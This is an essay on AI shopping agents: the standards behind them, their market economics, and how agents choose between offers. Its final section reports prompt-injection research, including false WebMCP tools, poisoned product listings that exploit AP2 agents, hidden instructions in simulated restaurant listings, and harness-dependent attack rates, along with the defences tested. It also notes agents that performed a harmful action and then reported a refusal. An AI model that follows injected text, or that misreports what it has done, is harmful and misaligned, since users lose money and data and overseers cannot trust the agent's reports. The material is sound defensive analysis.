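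OpenAI earns little from a fee on purchases in ChatGPT if people pay elsewhere, but it can sell advertising wherever they pay. It began testing advertisements in February 2026. Its new Business Agents are free at launch, but The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches Businesses In ChatGPT* reports that companies can pay to promote them. OpenAI promises to label these placements and keep them separate from ordinary answers. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT could soon let you talk directly to businesses*, claiming a profile doesn't guarantee a company more prominence in recommendations.

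OpenAI also keeps the conversations. Businesses get totals, such as the number of mentions and clicks, but can't read what users wrote, even to the business's own agent. This protects users' privacy, but it also means that the shop may learn only that Ana bought a quiet keyboard, while OpenAI knows why she wanted one.

Shopify is mostly interested in the payment. Payments and other merchant services bring in nearly 80% of its revenue, and it now lets outside agents such as Muse use its payment service, Shop Pay. Shopify earns money whenever a purchase goes through Shop Pay, whoever recommended the product, so it can work with every assistant.

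Google has published UCP for anyone to use, but it decides which shops can sell through its own assistant. According to Gillham, a shop must join a waiting list, get Google's approval and set up Google Pay. An assistant doesn't have to show a shop just because the two use the same standard.

Sam Ragsdale, whose start-up is building AgentCash, a service that helps agents pay for APIs, expects more of this. *The API economy may soon grow by tens of millions of customers* (Roberts, 2026) reports his warning that large AI companies will be tempted to steer people towards closed collections of APIs, much as cable companies once tried to sell the web as a bundle of channels. Ragsdale thinks open alternatives will win, though only after a "knife fight" in which each big company pushes the standard that favours it. Roberts adds that open alternatives always win, but the last round of open APIs suggests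 otherwise, since Twitter and Instagram closed theirs and survived. Ragsdale also has a financial interest in openness, because his business depends on agents being able to pay any service they find.

### Who can change a standard?

The companies that began these standards still run some of them, and have handed others to industry bodies.

| Standard | Begun by | Where decisions are made |
|---|---|---|
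| ACP | OpenAI and Stripe | The two companies |
| UCP | Google, Shopify and several retailers | A Tech Council of ten companies |
| MCP | Anthropic | Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation |
| WebMCP | Google and Microsoft | A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) |
| Web Bot Auth | Engineers at Cloudflare and Google | An IETF working group |
| AP2 | Google | A FIDO Alliance group chaired by Mastercard and Visa |
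| Cards and tokens for agents | Each payment company | Each payment company |

OpenAI can change ACP fairly freely. In March, it used one post to extend the standard to product discovery and to give up on Instant Checkout, the product ACP was written for. As Fortune (2025) pointed out at the launch, other assistants may adopt ACP too. They would then depend on a standard that changes with OpenAI's plans.

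More companies back UCP. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining UCP* that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined Google, Shopify, Etsy, Target and Wayfair on its council in April. Six of the sixteen seats were still empty. Amazon's arrival was a surprise because it had blocked several AI companies' crawlers and was suing Perplexity over a shopping agent. The ten members do not include OpenAI, Walmart or any small shop, although Etsy and Shopify depend on small sellers.

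Google's licence also lets anyone copy UCP and alter it. A company can add functions to the official version under its own web address without asking the council. But an altered or extended standard is useless until assistants and shops support it, and a few large companies decide whether most of them do. In April, Shopify moved 3,986 shops within about four days to a new version that was incompatible with the old one. The shopkeepers didn't have to do anything and presumably had no say in the change.

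A foundation such as the Linux Foundation makes it harder for the company that started a project to close it or favour its own products. Large companies still have more influence than other users, because they employ most of the engineers who have time to work on a standard. The IETF is more open, since anyone can join a working group and the group looks for rough agreement instead of counting votes. This takes time, and Web Bot Auth is already behind schedule.

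Some of this work also sounds more official than it is. WebMCP's community group can publish a specification, but it wouldn't be a W3C standard. According to Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack*, many of the IETF documents on agents' identity and permissions are drafts by individuals. Anyone can post such a draft, and it has no standing until a working group adopts it.

The payment companies share only some of their work. Mastercard has given the FIDO Alliance Verifiable Intent, a standard it developed with Google for recording what a user authorised. DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that the group led by Mastercard and Visa will build on both this and AP2. A second group, on how users delegate tasks to agents, is chaired by people from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. The Agentic AI Foundation's *How does agentic commerce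 work* explains that Stripe, Visa, American Express and Mastercard have each built a limited payment credential for agents, tied to their own network, and that nobody has published an open standard that works across all of them.

### One standard or several?

A shop that runs its own software may now have to supply a product feed for ChatGPT, a UCP checkout for Gemini and support for several payment credentials. In *The Protocol wars*, hectormart calls this a "fragmentation tax" on merchants and developers. Safety is another argument for a single standard. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, warns that without common rules security will be inconsistent and accountability unclear. A shared standard would also make it harder to keep collections of APIs closed, because a shop that opened to one assistant could open to the others at almost no extra cost.

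Some of the protocols that appear to compete serve different purposes. Fintech Brain Food's *The Agentic Payments Map* points out that buying from a shop, paying an invoice and paying another agent for data are different problems, so it makes sense to have different protocols for them. This doesn't explain why ACP and UCP both have a checkout, though.

Guy Wuollet, of the investment firm a16z crypto, told Roberts that a single standard matters less than it did 25 or 30 years ago because language models are good at understanding syntax and writing software. He is probably right about reading a product list, but errors matter more in payments, where a wrong guess about the amount can be very expensive.

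A stronger reason to keep several standards is that nobody knows yet how people will want to shop with agents. In September 2025 OpenAI expected them to pay in the chat. If the whole industry had settled on one standard designed for that, it would have had to start changing the standard six months later. Competition also lets shops switch to another standard if the companies behind the one they use start to favour themselves.

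Several standards will probably last for some years, because a few large companies can absorb the cost of supporting them. Shopify already supplies its merchants' products to ChatGPT and provides UCP to the same merchants. OpenAI accepts product feeds through Salesforce and Stripe. Many of the companies involved have also worked with both sides. Stripe helped write ACP and sits on UCP's council, while Etsy and Walmart worked on UCP and sold through Instant Checkout. ACP and UCP also overlap less in practice now that OpenAI has turned to product discovery.

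This arrangement makes small shops more dependent on their hosts. A keyboard seller on Shopify can use a new standard without writing any code, but only once Shopify supports it, and only with the functions Shopify chooses. If she moves to her own software, she has to build and maintain each connection herself or lose the customers who come through it.

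## What happens when agents buy from and sell to one another?

Economists who study AI agents expect them to lower transaction costs. Someone shopping for a keyboard compares only a few shops because each comparison takes time, but her agent can ask fifty for a price and haggle with any that are willing. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents can cheaply do much of the work behind these costs, such as finding prices, negotiating terms and checking that the other side keeps to them.

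Buyers might then depend less on platforms. Amazon is useful partly because it puts many sellers in one place and makes them describe their goods in the same way. If Ana's agent can question each shop's own agent, she needs Amazon less for this, though she may still want someone to vet the sellers and settle disputes. It also matters who supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent that the user brings from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the platform lends her. The platform's agent may work better on that platform, but it can steer her towards the offers the platform prefers.

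### Fifty quotes instead of five

The standard model of search shows how much a buyer could gain. Prices lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and each quote costs the buyer *c* in time or computing. She collects quotes one by one. If her best price so far is *p*, the next quote beats it with probability *p* and then saves her *p*/2 on average, so she can expect to save *p*²/2. Another quote is worth its cost only while that exceeds *c*. She should therefore stop at the first price below

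r = √(2c)

A quote falls below *r* with probability *r*, so she needs 1/*r* quotes on average. If *c* falls from 0.02 to 0.0002, *r* falls from 0.2 to 0.02, and the expected number of quotes rises from 5 to 50. For a keyboard that costs between $60 and $100, depending on the shop, this means:

| | Searching herself | Using an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each quote | 80 cents | 0.8 cents |
| Stops at the first price below | $68.00 | $60.80 |
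| Expected number of quotes | 5 | 50 |
| Average price paid | $64.00 | $60.40 |
| Average cost of searching | $4.00 | $0.40 |
| Total | $68.00 | $60.80 |

The buyer saves $7.20, but the shops now answer ten times as many enquiries for each sale. Something similar has already happened in hiring. Applying for a job now takes so little effort that, according to Shahidi and colleagues, many firms report several times more applications than in previous years, which makes it harder to pick the right person.

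The model also assumes that shops don't react. If every buyer compared fifty prices, a shop charging $95 would sell almost nothing and would have to cut its price. Economists predicted that the internet would have this effect, yet large price differences survived. Shahidi and colleagues give two reasons. Better search helps people find products that suit them better, and they will pay more for those. Sellers also learned to make prices hard to compare. Agents may see through some of these tricks, and they are probably most useful in markets where firms profit from customers' mistakes, such as choosing a phone contract that doesn't match how they use their phones.

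Bargaining could change too, because an agent can wait with little trouble. It could start negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday rental in summer 2027. But Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, warn of a race to the bottom, since buyers and sellers each gain by sending an agent less eager to agree than they are. Suppose Ana would pay $80 for a keyboard and the shop would accept $60. If her agent refuses to go above $65 and the shop's refuses to go below $75, Ana and the shop lose a sale that would have suited them both.

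An agent also has to know what its user wants. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Annie Liang in which imperfect AI copies of people search for partners among an unlimited number of other copies. When enough characteristics matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates themselves. This result is theoretical and concerns matching people, and fewer characteristics matter when choosing a keyboard. Still, the result shows that more searching can't make up for a poor idea of what to look for.

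### A market of simulated restaurants

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft, tested whether agents search and compare in this way. They built a simulated market in which some agents buy for customers and others sell for Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. A customer might want crispy flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent searches a directory, writes to some of the restaurants, receives offers and pays for one.

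A purchase's score is its value to the customer minus the price. The value is zero if anything she asked for is missing; otherwise, Bansal and colleagues set it at twice the average price. If flautas cost $11 on average, buying them for $10 from a restaurant that has everything she asked for scores $12. If she asked for live music and the restaurant has none, the same purchase scores −$10.

When given the three best matches to choose from, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, but the leading models still beat a buyer who chose the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes without asking about the seating or the music. Asking questions therefore helped, as the economists predicted.

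More choice made the results worse, however. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total score fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (which ran with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models wrote to only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to all of them, but models that wrote to more businesses didn't generally get better results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses fill up the agent's context and bring in poor early offers.

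Those early offers matter because agents accepted the first one they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. GPT-4.1 did so least often. When hiring contractors, it accepted the first offer in 60% of cases and the third in 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. Bansal and colleagues put the usual advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times.

A customer loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers, so these ratios don't measure how much she loses. But an agent that always takes the first offer, whatever the price, doesn't benefit from cheaper quotes. In the keyboard example, it would pay $80 on average, $16 more than the person who does her own search. Sellers would also have more reason to answer quickly than to charge less.

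Some businesses in the experiment cheated. They claimed false awards, invented thousands of happy customers, warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants or hid instructions to the buyer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. With GPT-4o and two small open models, hidden instructions often diverted every payment to the cheating business. The market had no reviews and the agents didn't learn from one purchase to the next, so cheating couldn't damage a business's reputation.

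### Position, labels and wording

Agents also have habits when they choose from a list. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed agents a mock shop page with eight products of one kind, such as staplers or toothpaste, in two rows of four. The researchers randomized the positions, prices, ratings and labels to measure the effect of each separately.

They fitted a model in which every product has a score, and its chance of being the agent's choice is proportional to *e* raised to that score. If a label adds β to the score of a product that agents choose with probability *p*, the new probability is

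p′ = p × e^β / (1 − p + p × e^β)

For Claude Sonnet 4, the label "Overall Pick" added 1.060, which raises a 10% chance to 24.3%. The first three rows of the table show what becomes of a 10% chance with each model:

| Change to one product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the label "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Gets the label "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
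| Rating rises by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price rise that cancels out a move to the top row | about 100% | about 100% | 17% |

All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the left column and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the two middle columns. A shop therefore can't sell one position as the best for every agent.

An agent-facing interface doesn't solve this problem. Allouah and colleagues repeated the test with a plain list of product data, as an API would return it, and the models still favoured certain positions. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first product in the list, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The study doesn't show that agents choose worse than people do, because it had no human shoppers for comparison, and people also favour products at the top of a page and products with badges.

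Sellers can take advantage of these habits. In the same study, a language model rewrote one product's description without inventing any features. In three quarters of the cases the product's share of sales didn't change detectably, but one mousepad gained 21.8 percentage points with GPT-4.1.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much persuasive wording is worth in money. They showed a model two matched products, added a sentence to one of them and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six kinds of wording seemed about equally strong, since the model chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time for each kind. But the price increase needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or $1.60 to $21.40 on $100 headphones.

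Some of these sentences would be useful if true, such as a claim that 10,000 customers had chosen the product. Others add no information, such as "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" in place of "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". The two state the same fact, but the first wording produced one of the largest premiums over the second. The full set of tests ran only on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

Model behaviour also changes quickly. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to the top one. The exact figures from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to current models, although the general problem may well persist.

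In *Toolflation* (2026), a study of newer models, agents sold software tools to other agents in 20 markets in September 2026. The sellers ran on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and they rewrote their descriptions in 77% to 100% of their turns. The market rejected 1,635 of Claude Opus 5's submissions because they were too long. The counts show that current models compete through wording when they sell, but they don't show how much worse the buyers' choices became.

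Models also differ in how they bargain. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) compared them in a market where buyers and sellers post prices. Agents using a large Gemini model typically closed a deal while the two sides were still about 50 cents apart. Those using a large GPT model mostly waited until the gap had almost disappeared, which gets a better price but risks losing the deal. The first price posted also tended to pull the other side's opening offers towards it.

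### Trials with real goods

Anthropic has run two small trials in which its models traded real things. In Project Vend (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, ordering the stock and setting the prices. The shop lost money. Employees talked the model into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also did not accept an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15. Its customers were people, and some enjoyed testing its limits, so they may have been harder on it than ordinary shoppers.

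In Project Deal (2026), agents acted for both buyers and sellers. Sixty-nine employees received $100 each and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents advertised the goods, haggled and closed deals without checking back with them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, averaging about $22, and the employees exchanged the goods afterwards.

In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some employees Claude Opus 4.5 and others the smaller Haiku 4.5. Opus got better prices on average, but the people with the weaker model considered their deals about as fair. This is worrying if better agents cost more, because people with weaker ones could lose money in every negotiation without noticing. The participants were colleagues trading cheap second-hand goods, though, and strangers might bargain harder.

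### When many agents share a model

Agents that each shop fairly well can still cause problems together if they make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people want a quiet keyboard, and each agent has a 10% chance of buying a noisy one. If the mistakes are independent, about 100 people get a noisy keyboard, nearly always between 80 and 120. If all the agents run the same model and make the same choice, either nobody gets one or all 1,000 do. Real agents fall between these two cases, because users word their requests differently and a model's answers vary.

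Hadfield and Koh explain that in a large market, independent mistakes in both directions cancel out, so prices still reflect what people want. When many agents make the same mistake, it can distort prices. The maker of the noisy keyboard may see its sales soar, raise the price and build a second factory.

Shared preferences have the same effect, even when no agent makes an obvious mistake. In tests by Allouah and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. If a popular assistant switched from Claude Sonnet 4 to either of the others, Fitbit could lose nearly half of that watch's sales through the assistant overnight. In the same tests, no model ever chose certain brands of stapler.

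Educating Silicon's *Selling to Agents* speculates that new products will struggle because models stick to products that appeared in their training data. An update to the essay weakens this idea by citing data that Claude models of the 4.6 generation pick newer software tools more often than those of the 4.5 generation, released only four months earlier.

Copies of an agent may also act at the same moment. If 1,000 copies are waiting for a keyboard to drop below $65, they may all order at once from a shop that has only fifty. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino (2025), in *Beyond the Sum*, count exact copying and reactions within milliseconds among agents' advantages, but the same traits may also cause this kind of rush. Hadfield and Koh note that in financial markets, trading programs probably worsened the "Flash Crash" of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

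Sellers' agents might also keep prices high without any agreement. Suppose two shops buy a keyboard for $50, sell it for $70 and split ten sales a day, so each earns $100 a day. If one cuts its price to $68, it gets all ten sales and earns $180 a day until the other matches it, after which each earns $90. If the rival takes a day to respond, the first shop gains $80 and then loses $10 a day, which cancels the gain in eight days. If the rival's software responds within a minute, the gain is only about 6 cents, so neither shop has a reason to cut its price.

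Hadfield and Koh also report that pricing programs may get stuck at high prices simply because they don't try enough low ones. In that case, making them experiment more would bring prices down. The distinction matters to regulators because more experimenting may not help if the programs have instead learned to punish price cuts.

The evidence for these effects varies a lot:

| Effect | Observed | Conjectured |
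|---|---|---|
| Shared tastes | Models concentrate on certain products in mock shops | Whole brands fail because one popular model ignores them |
| Simultaneous moves | Trading programs probably worsened the 2010 crash | Shopping agents cause sudden shortages or price swings |
| High prices without agreement | Independent programs raised prices in simulated markets, and there is evidence from German petrol stations after 2017 | Shops' language-model agents do the same in ordinary retail |

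Simulations can't always close the gap between the two columns. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models a market in which position adds as much as 1.30 to a product's appeal to an agent, while differences in quality and price account for only about 0.15, so position necessarily decides most sales. Allouah and colleagues found large position effects, but a large enough price difference outweighed them.

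### Better rules for the market

It may be easier to change a market's rules than to train every agent out of its habits. A platform could shuffle its search results for each buyer so that no seller is always first. Shuffling is fair to sellers, but it doesn't help an agent that picks whatever is listed first. To help that agent, its software could collect offers for a minute and work out each one's total price before showing them to the model. A shop that answered in one second would then no longer have an advantage over one that took thirty.

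The same delay could make price cuts more attractive. If shops could change their prices only once a day, a shop that undercut its rival would keep the extra customers for at least a day. But prices would also respond more slowly to real changes, such as a shortage.

A small charge for each quote would reduce the number of enquiries. In the keyboard example, adding one cent to the agent's cost of 0.8 cents per quote lowers the expected number of quotes from 50 to 33 and raises the buyer's total cost by only 40 cents. The shops collect most of that increase as fees. Shahidi and colleagues mention that Cloudflare already lets websites charge automated visitors in a similar way.

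Disclosure is harder to get right. Agents choose products labeled "Sponsored" less often, so sellers have an incentive to avoid the label. A label beside the product may also not be enough if the assistant itself promotes the product in conversation. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people, in which active persuasion by an AI led many more of them to choose sponsored e-books than ordinary search placement did. When participants could swap the book for $1, there was no clear sign that they valued it less. Allouah and colleagues suggest publishing how each model tends to choose products, including how strongly position and labels affect its choices, so that users could at least compare agents before choosing one.

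Reputation works well for shops because a shop can't easily change its identity. An agent can restart under a new name, so records of its behaviour are useful only if they are tied to a lasting identity. Hadfield and Koh ask whether one broken contract, perhaps an accident, should count against an agent forever. Long records can also draw all the business to a few agents with a good history and leave newcomers with none. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) argues more broadly that our economic institutions were developed for people and rest on assumptions about what people can do. A market has to decide whether a good record belongs to one agent, to all its copies or to the company that runs them.

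Simple rules help as well. In a sealed second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) examined the plans that models wrote for such auctions. GPT-5 formally derived the right strategy in 55% of its plans and made no bidding errors in those. But 145 of Claude Sonnet 5's 1,650 plans used the strategy for an auction in which winners pay their own bid, and the resulting bids were $8.81 too low on average. An auction with a rising price is simpler for an agent, which only has to decide whether to stay in.

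The most cautious proposal is to keep agents' markets partly separate from the rest of the economy. Tomašev and colleagues, in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), call such a market a "sandbox economy" and ask how easily its effects should pass into the human economy. Agents could trade computing time or data using credits that nobody can exchange for dollars, so a crash would do little harm outside the market. Ana's keyboard can't come from such a market, because somebody has to pay real money for it and somebody has to ship it. For ordinary shopping, separation can only be partial, for example through a spending limit or a pause in trading when prices move unusually fast.

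## How can an interface built for agents be turned against them?

An ordinary program keeps its instructions apart from its data. If someone names a product "delete all orders", a properly written shop program displays the name and deletes nothing. A language model lacks this separation because it receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls as one stream of text, and has to infer which parts to follow. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give the user's words priority, which makes mistakes less likely but doesn't eliminate them.

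In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places text in material that an agent reads, so that the agent takes it for an instruction. The attacker doesn't need a password or access to the model. The text can be in a tool's description, which the agent reads when it chooses a tool, or in a tool's reply, for example in a customer review or an error message. It may imitate something the agent expects, such as a shop rule or a step required before payment.

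### Where the trouble gets in

Attacks and faults can enter at several points. These examples use the keyboard shop and Ana, its customer:

| Weak point | What could happen |
|---|---|
| False tool description | A tool that claims to check addresses sends Ana's address to a stranger |
| Tool changed after approval | Ana approves a harmless price-comparison tool, and its owner rewrites it a month later |
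| Poisoned product listing | A seller's text convinces the agent that the cheaper keyboard is no longer available |
| Tool that asks for too much data | A delivery-quote tool has a field for Ana's date of birth, and the agent fills it in |
| Agent with too much permission | An agent that only has to track a parcel can also cancel orders, so any successful attack does more damage |

An agent can give away too much data even when nobody tries to trick it. For example, an agent choosing a university course may fill in a credit-card field simply because the form has one. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested web-browsing agents on pages that offered an unsafe action, such as submitting sensitive information. One agent, SeeAct, took the unsafe action in 50% of tests on pages without injected text and in 49% of tests on pages with it. Obvious attack text sometimes made the models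 more careful.

### False tools on a real page

WebMCP lets a web page offer tools to an agent in the browser. Most shop pages also run scripts from other companies, for advertising or counting visitors. These scripts have the same rights on the page as the shop's own code, so any of them can register a tool.

In June 2026 Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, tested what a malicious script could do with this power. Agents running GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had four tasks: saving an article, emailing a sales report, checking out with a coupon and updating a graphics driver. An attack succeeded if the agent called the false tool and data from the task reached the attacker. These are averages over the three models:

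| Manipulation | Attack succeeded | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a genuine tool with a false one of the same name | 94% | 18% |
| Register the tool's name before the site does | 100% | 17% |
| Describe the false tool as a required step | 59% | 81% |
| Hide that description in 1,203 words of compliance text | 36% | 85% |

Replacing a tool nearly always worked, but it usually ruined the task, so the user would notice that something had gone wrong. The false descriptions worked less often but are harder to detect, because the user still got her report or her order. (Lee and colleagues didn't test whether people would notice.)

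A better model helps against false descriptions but not against replaced tools. False descriptions succeeded 74% of the time with two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 59% of the time with the three newer ones. Claude Opus 4.6 ignored the long compliance text in all 40 runs, while Gemini followed it in 72%. A replaced tool has the name and purpose the agent is looking for, so even a careful model has little basis for rejecting it.

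The effect of the "read-only" label is unclear. A false tool with this label and no incriminating description succeeded 87% of the time in one test and 6% in another. The tool in the first test also had an official-sounding name, which can attract calls by itself.

Lee and colleagues then tried two defences. The first rejected any tool whose name was already taken by a tool from another source, and the second restricted what data an outside company's tools could receive. The success rate of every attack in the table fell to 0%. In most attempts the agent still called the false tool, but no data got out. This is encouraging because ordinary software can prevent the harm even when the model has been fooled.

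However, the experiment used a stand-in for Chrome's own version of WebMCP, ran the agents outside the browser, and simulated the check on where each tool came from. The same team's follow-up, *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026), explains that a page cannot reliably tell the shop's scripts from an advertiser's, since both count as coming from the shop's address. Browsers would have to supply this information before the defences could work as well on real sites as in the experiment.

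### Poisoned listings and valid signatures

The signed mandates in AP2 prove what a user approved, but they can't protect the choice that comes before the signature. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) attacked a shopping agent built on the first version of AP2 and running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent had to find basketball shoes for outdoor use. When they added an instruction to one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all 10 trials, compared with none without the instruction. In six of the ten, the product clearly conflicted with what the user wanted.

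In the second attack, a dishonest user asked for another customer's data and got it in 2 trials out of 10, while the signatures stayed valid. Ten trials of one task on one model can show that such attacks are possible, but not how common they would be. The second attack also depended on an ordinary fault, because the company holding the payment details should refuse such a request even if the agent makes it.

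Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a larger test on the sample code for AP2's current version. They used small Gemini models, like the sample agents' defaults, and put all the attacks in merchants' text. Instructions to fetch another customer's payment details succeeded in 90% of 50 trials. Instructions to alter the order, for example by adding an item or raising a price, succeeded in 56%. These rates come from the third round of wording, up from 32% and 14% in the first, so they reflect what a persistent attacker can achieve.

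The third attack contained no instruction. The seller claimed, for example, that the cheaper product had been discontinued and that a more expensive one had replaced it. The agent recommended the more expensive product in 73.3% of 90 trials. Across 17 Google models, the rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3%. It was 41.1% for GPT-5.5 and only 1.2% for Claude Opus 5, which, for instance, checked with the merchant or declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand. Developers can therefore probably train models to resist such claims, but shoppers can't easily tell whether their agent has had that training.

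The third attack is an old sales trick. A salesperson can tell a customer the same lie in person, but a lie in a listing reaches every agent that reads it. The study had no human shoppers for comparison, so it doesn't show whether agents are easier to fool than people.

How the text reached the agent also mattered. When Louck and colleagues pasted the strongest version into a chat with Google's consumer assistant, it recommended the cheaper product all eight times. When the assistant fetched the same text from a web page, it recommended the more expensive one in all 12 trials. Agents normally get merchants' text by fetching it.

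### The same model in different software

An agent's security depends both on how well its model resists attacks and on the software around the model, often called a harness, which controls what the model reads, how it plans and which actions go through. Wu, Chen and colleagues put seven models into six open-source harnesses for browsing and attacked them through web pages and malicious user requests. GPT-4o resisted 83.79% of attacks in Agent-E but only 42.89% in Skyvern 2.0. The researchers counted a failed attack as resistance only if the agent could complete a harmless version of the same task, so Agent-E's higher rate isn't just due to it being less capable.

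Overall, 32.55% of attacks on the open-source agents succeeded, compared with 16.85% for a commercial agent from Anthropic and 15.14% for one from Google. Most of the models in the open-source tests are no longer current, but the finding about harnesses doesn't depend on their exact scores.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on structured interfaces. It contains mock versions of more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack. In 1,998 tasks, an honest user made an ordinary request while an outsider tried to misdirect the agent. Attack success rates ranged from 17.7%, for GPT-5.5 in a harness called OpenClaw, to 55.7%, for Gemini 3 Pro in Google's Agent Development Kit. Nearly all the agents refused when Chen and colleagues asked them directly for the same harmful actions.

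The harness affected the success rate here too. Attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 46.7% of the time in OpenAI's Agents SDK and 35.6% in OpenClaw, but an automated attacker had developed the attacks against the OpenAI software, which probably exaggerates the difference. The benchmark includes only attacks that had already worked on a test agent, so its rates are useful for comparing agents but don't predict how often attacks would succeed in everyday use.

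Some agents carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it. Chen and colleagues think this happens because the harness lets a model send several tool calls at once, before it has considered what each will do. A refusal in the agent's final message is therefore poor evidence that the agent didn't carry out the action.

### Safer than a web page?

There are three good arguments that structured interfaces are safer. The first is that a service can narrow an agent's permissions. A misled agent with a delegated token can do only what the token allows, while one browsing while logged in as Ana can do whatever she can.

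The second argument is that typed inputs and replies leave less room for hidden text. A price field holds a number, so a seller can't put a sentence in it. Descriptions and reviews are still free text, but software can check some of their claims against the other fields. If a seller writes in a listing that the $64 keyboard is discontinued, but the shop's stock field shows it as available, the agent's software can rely on the field. A shop could falsify the field too, but then it couldn't sell the cheaper keyboard to other agents either.

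Third, an interface can log the name, inputs and result of every call. These logs are easier to search than a series of clicks and screenshots. But when a false claim leads an agent to buy something, the log looks much like that of an honest purchase.

One disadvantage of agent interfaces is that people are less likely to notice an attack. Someone watching an agent browse the web might notice a strange pop-up or a form that requires too much information, but a tool's description usually passes between two programs without a person seeing it. Web pages offer only limited protection, since they can also contain text that people can't see, and few users will watch an agent they use to save time.

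Users also tend to approve a tool server only once, when they connect it. Ana's agent may then use the server for months while the server's owner changes the tools.

The third objection is that a flaw in a shared standard can reach everyone who adopts it. The sample AP2 agent that Louck and colleagues attacked, meant for purchases with the user present, leaves the limits in its mandates empty, so a developer who builds on it has to know to fill them in. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues identified 48 threats to AP2 in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) and rated eight as high. One concern is a tool server that serves both the shopper's agent and the shop's, because whoever controls it can influence both sides of a purchase. They had to build their own test system because no complete public one existed. A shared standard can also spread repairs quickly if adopters install them.

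None of these studies directly compared the same attack on the same agent through an API and through web pages. The closest evidence comes from the mock services, where attacks through tool descriptions and skills (packaged instructions that an agent loads for a particular job) succeeded more often than attacks in ordinary content such as emails. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents treat tools as part of themselves and content as coming from outside. If so, structured interfaces add a channel that agents trust too much. These interfaces make it easier to limit what a misled agent can do, but there is no good evidence that they make an agent harder to mislead.

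### Checking the tools and the text

The simplest defence against tools that change after approval is for the agent's software to store a fingerprint of the description the user approved and stop if the description no longer matches. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of defences for MCP, lists scanners that do this and also search descriptions for hidden instructions. A signature also proves who wrote the description. Neither check catches a description that was false from the start, or a server that changes what a tool does but leaves its description the same. A tool's replies can't be checked against a stored fingerprint because they differ from call to call.

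Another defence is to separate untrusted text from decisions. *WebMCP-Phalanx* uses two models. The first reads suspicious descriptions and replies but can't call any tools. The second can call tools but receives only text that has passed the first model's check. Without a defence, attacks in descriptions succeeded in 69 of 80 attempts, and attacks in replies in 42 of 80. With the two models, successful attacks fell to 0 and 2. Merely labelling each tool's source made almost no difference (71 and 38). Like the June study it follows up, *WebMCP-Phalanx* used a stand-in for the browser's own WebMCP.

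The protection was much weaker against an attacker who knew how it worked. An attacker who had the checking model's instructions and was told which attempts had succeeded got past it in 15 of 16 cases, mostly by moving the message from the tool's description into its name. The system could close this gap by blocking calls until it has checked the name too. A false claim about stock would probably be harder to stop, because it contains no instruction and the checking model may be unable to detect that it is false.

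A tool's output can also influence an agent after the tool is removed. In one test, a tool on the first page returned instructions to make a bank transfer. Removing the tool when the agent moved to the next page reduced the attack's success rate only from 80% to 70%, because the instructions were still in the agent's conversation. The attack failed every time once the software also treated the removed tool's output as untrusted.

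### Limits for each task

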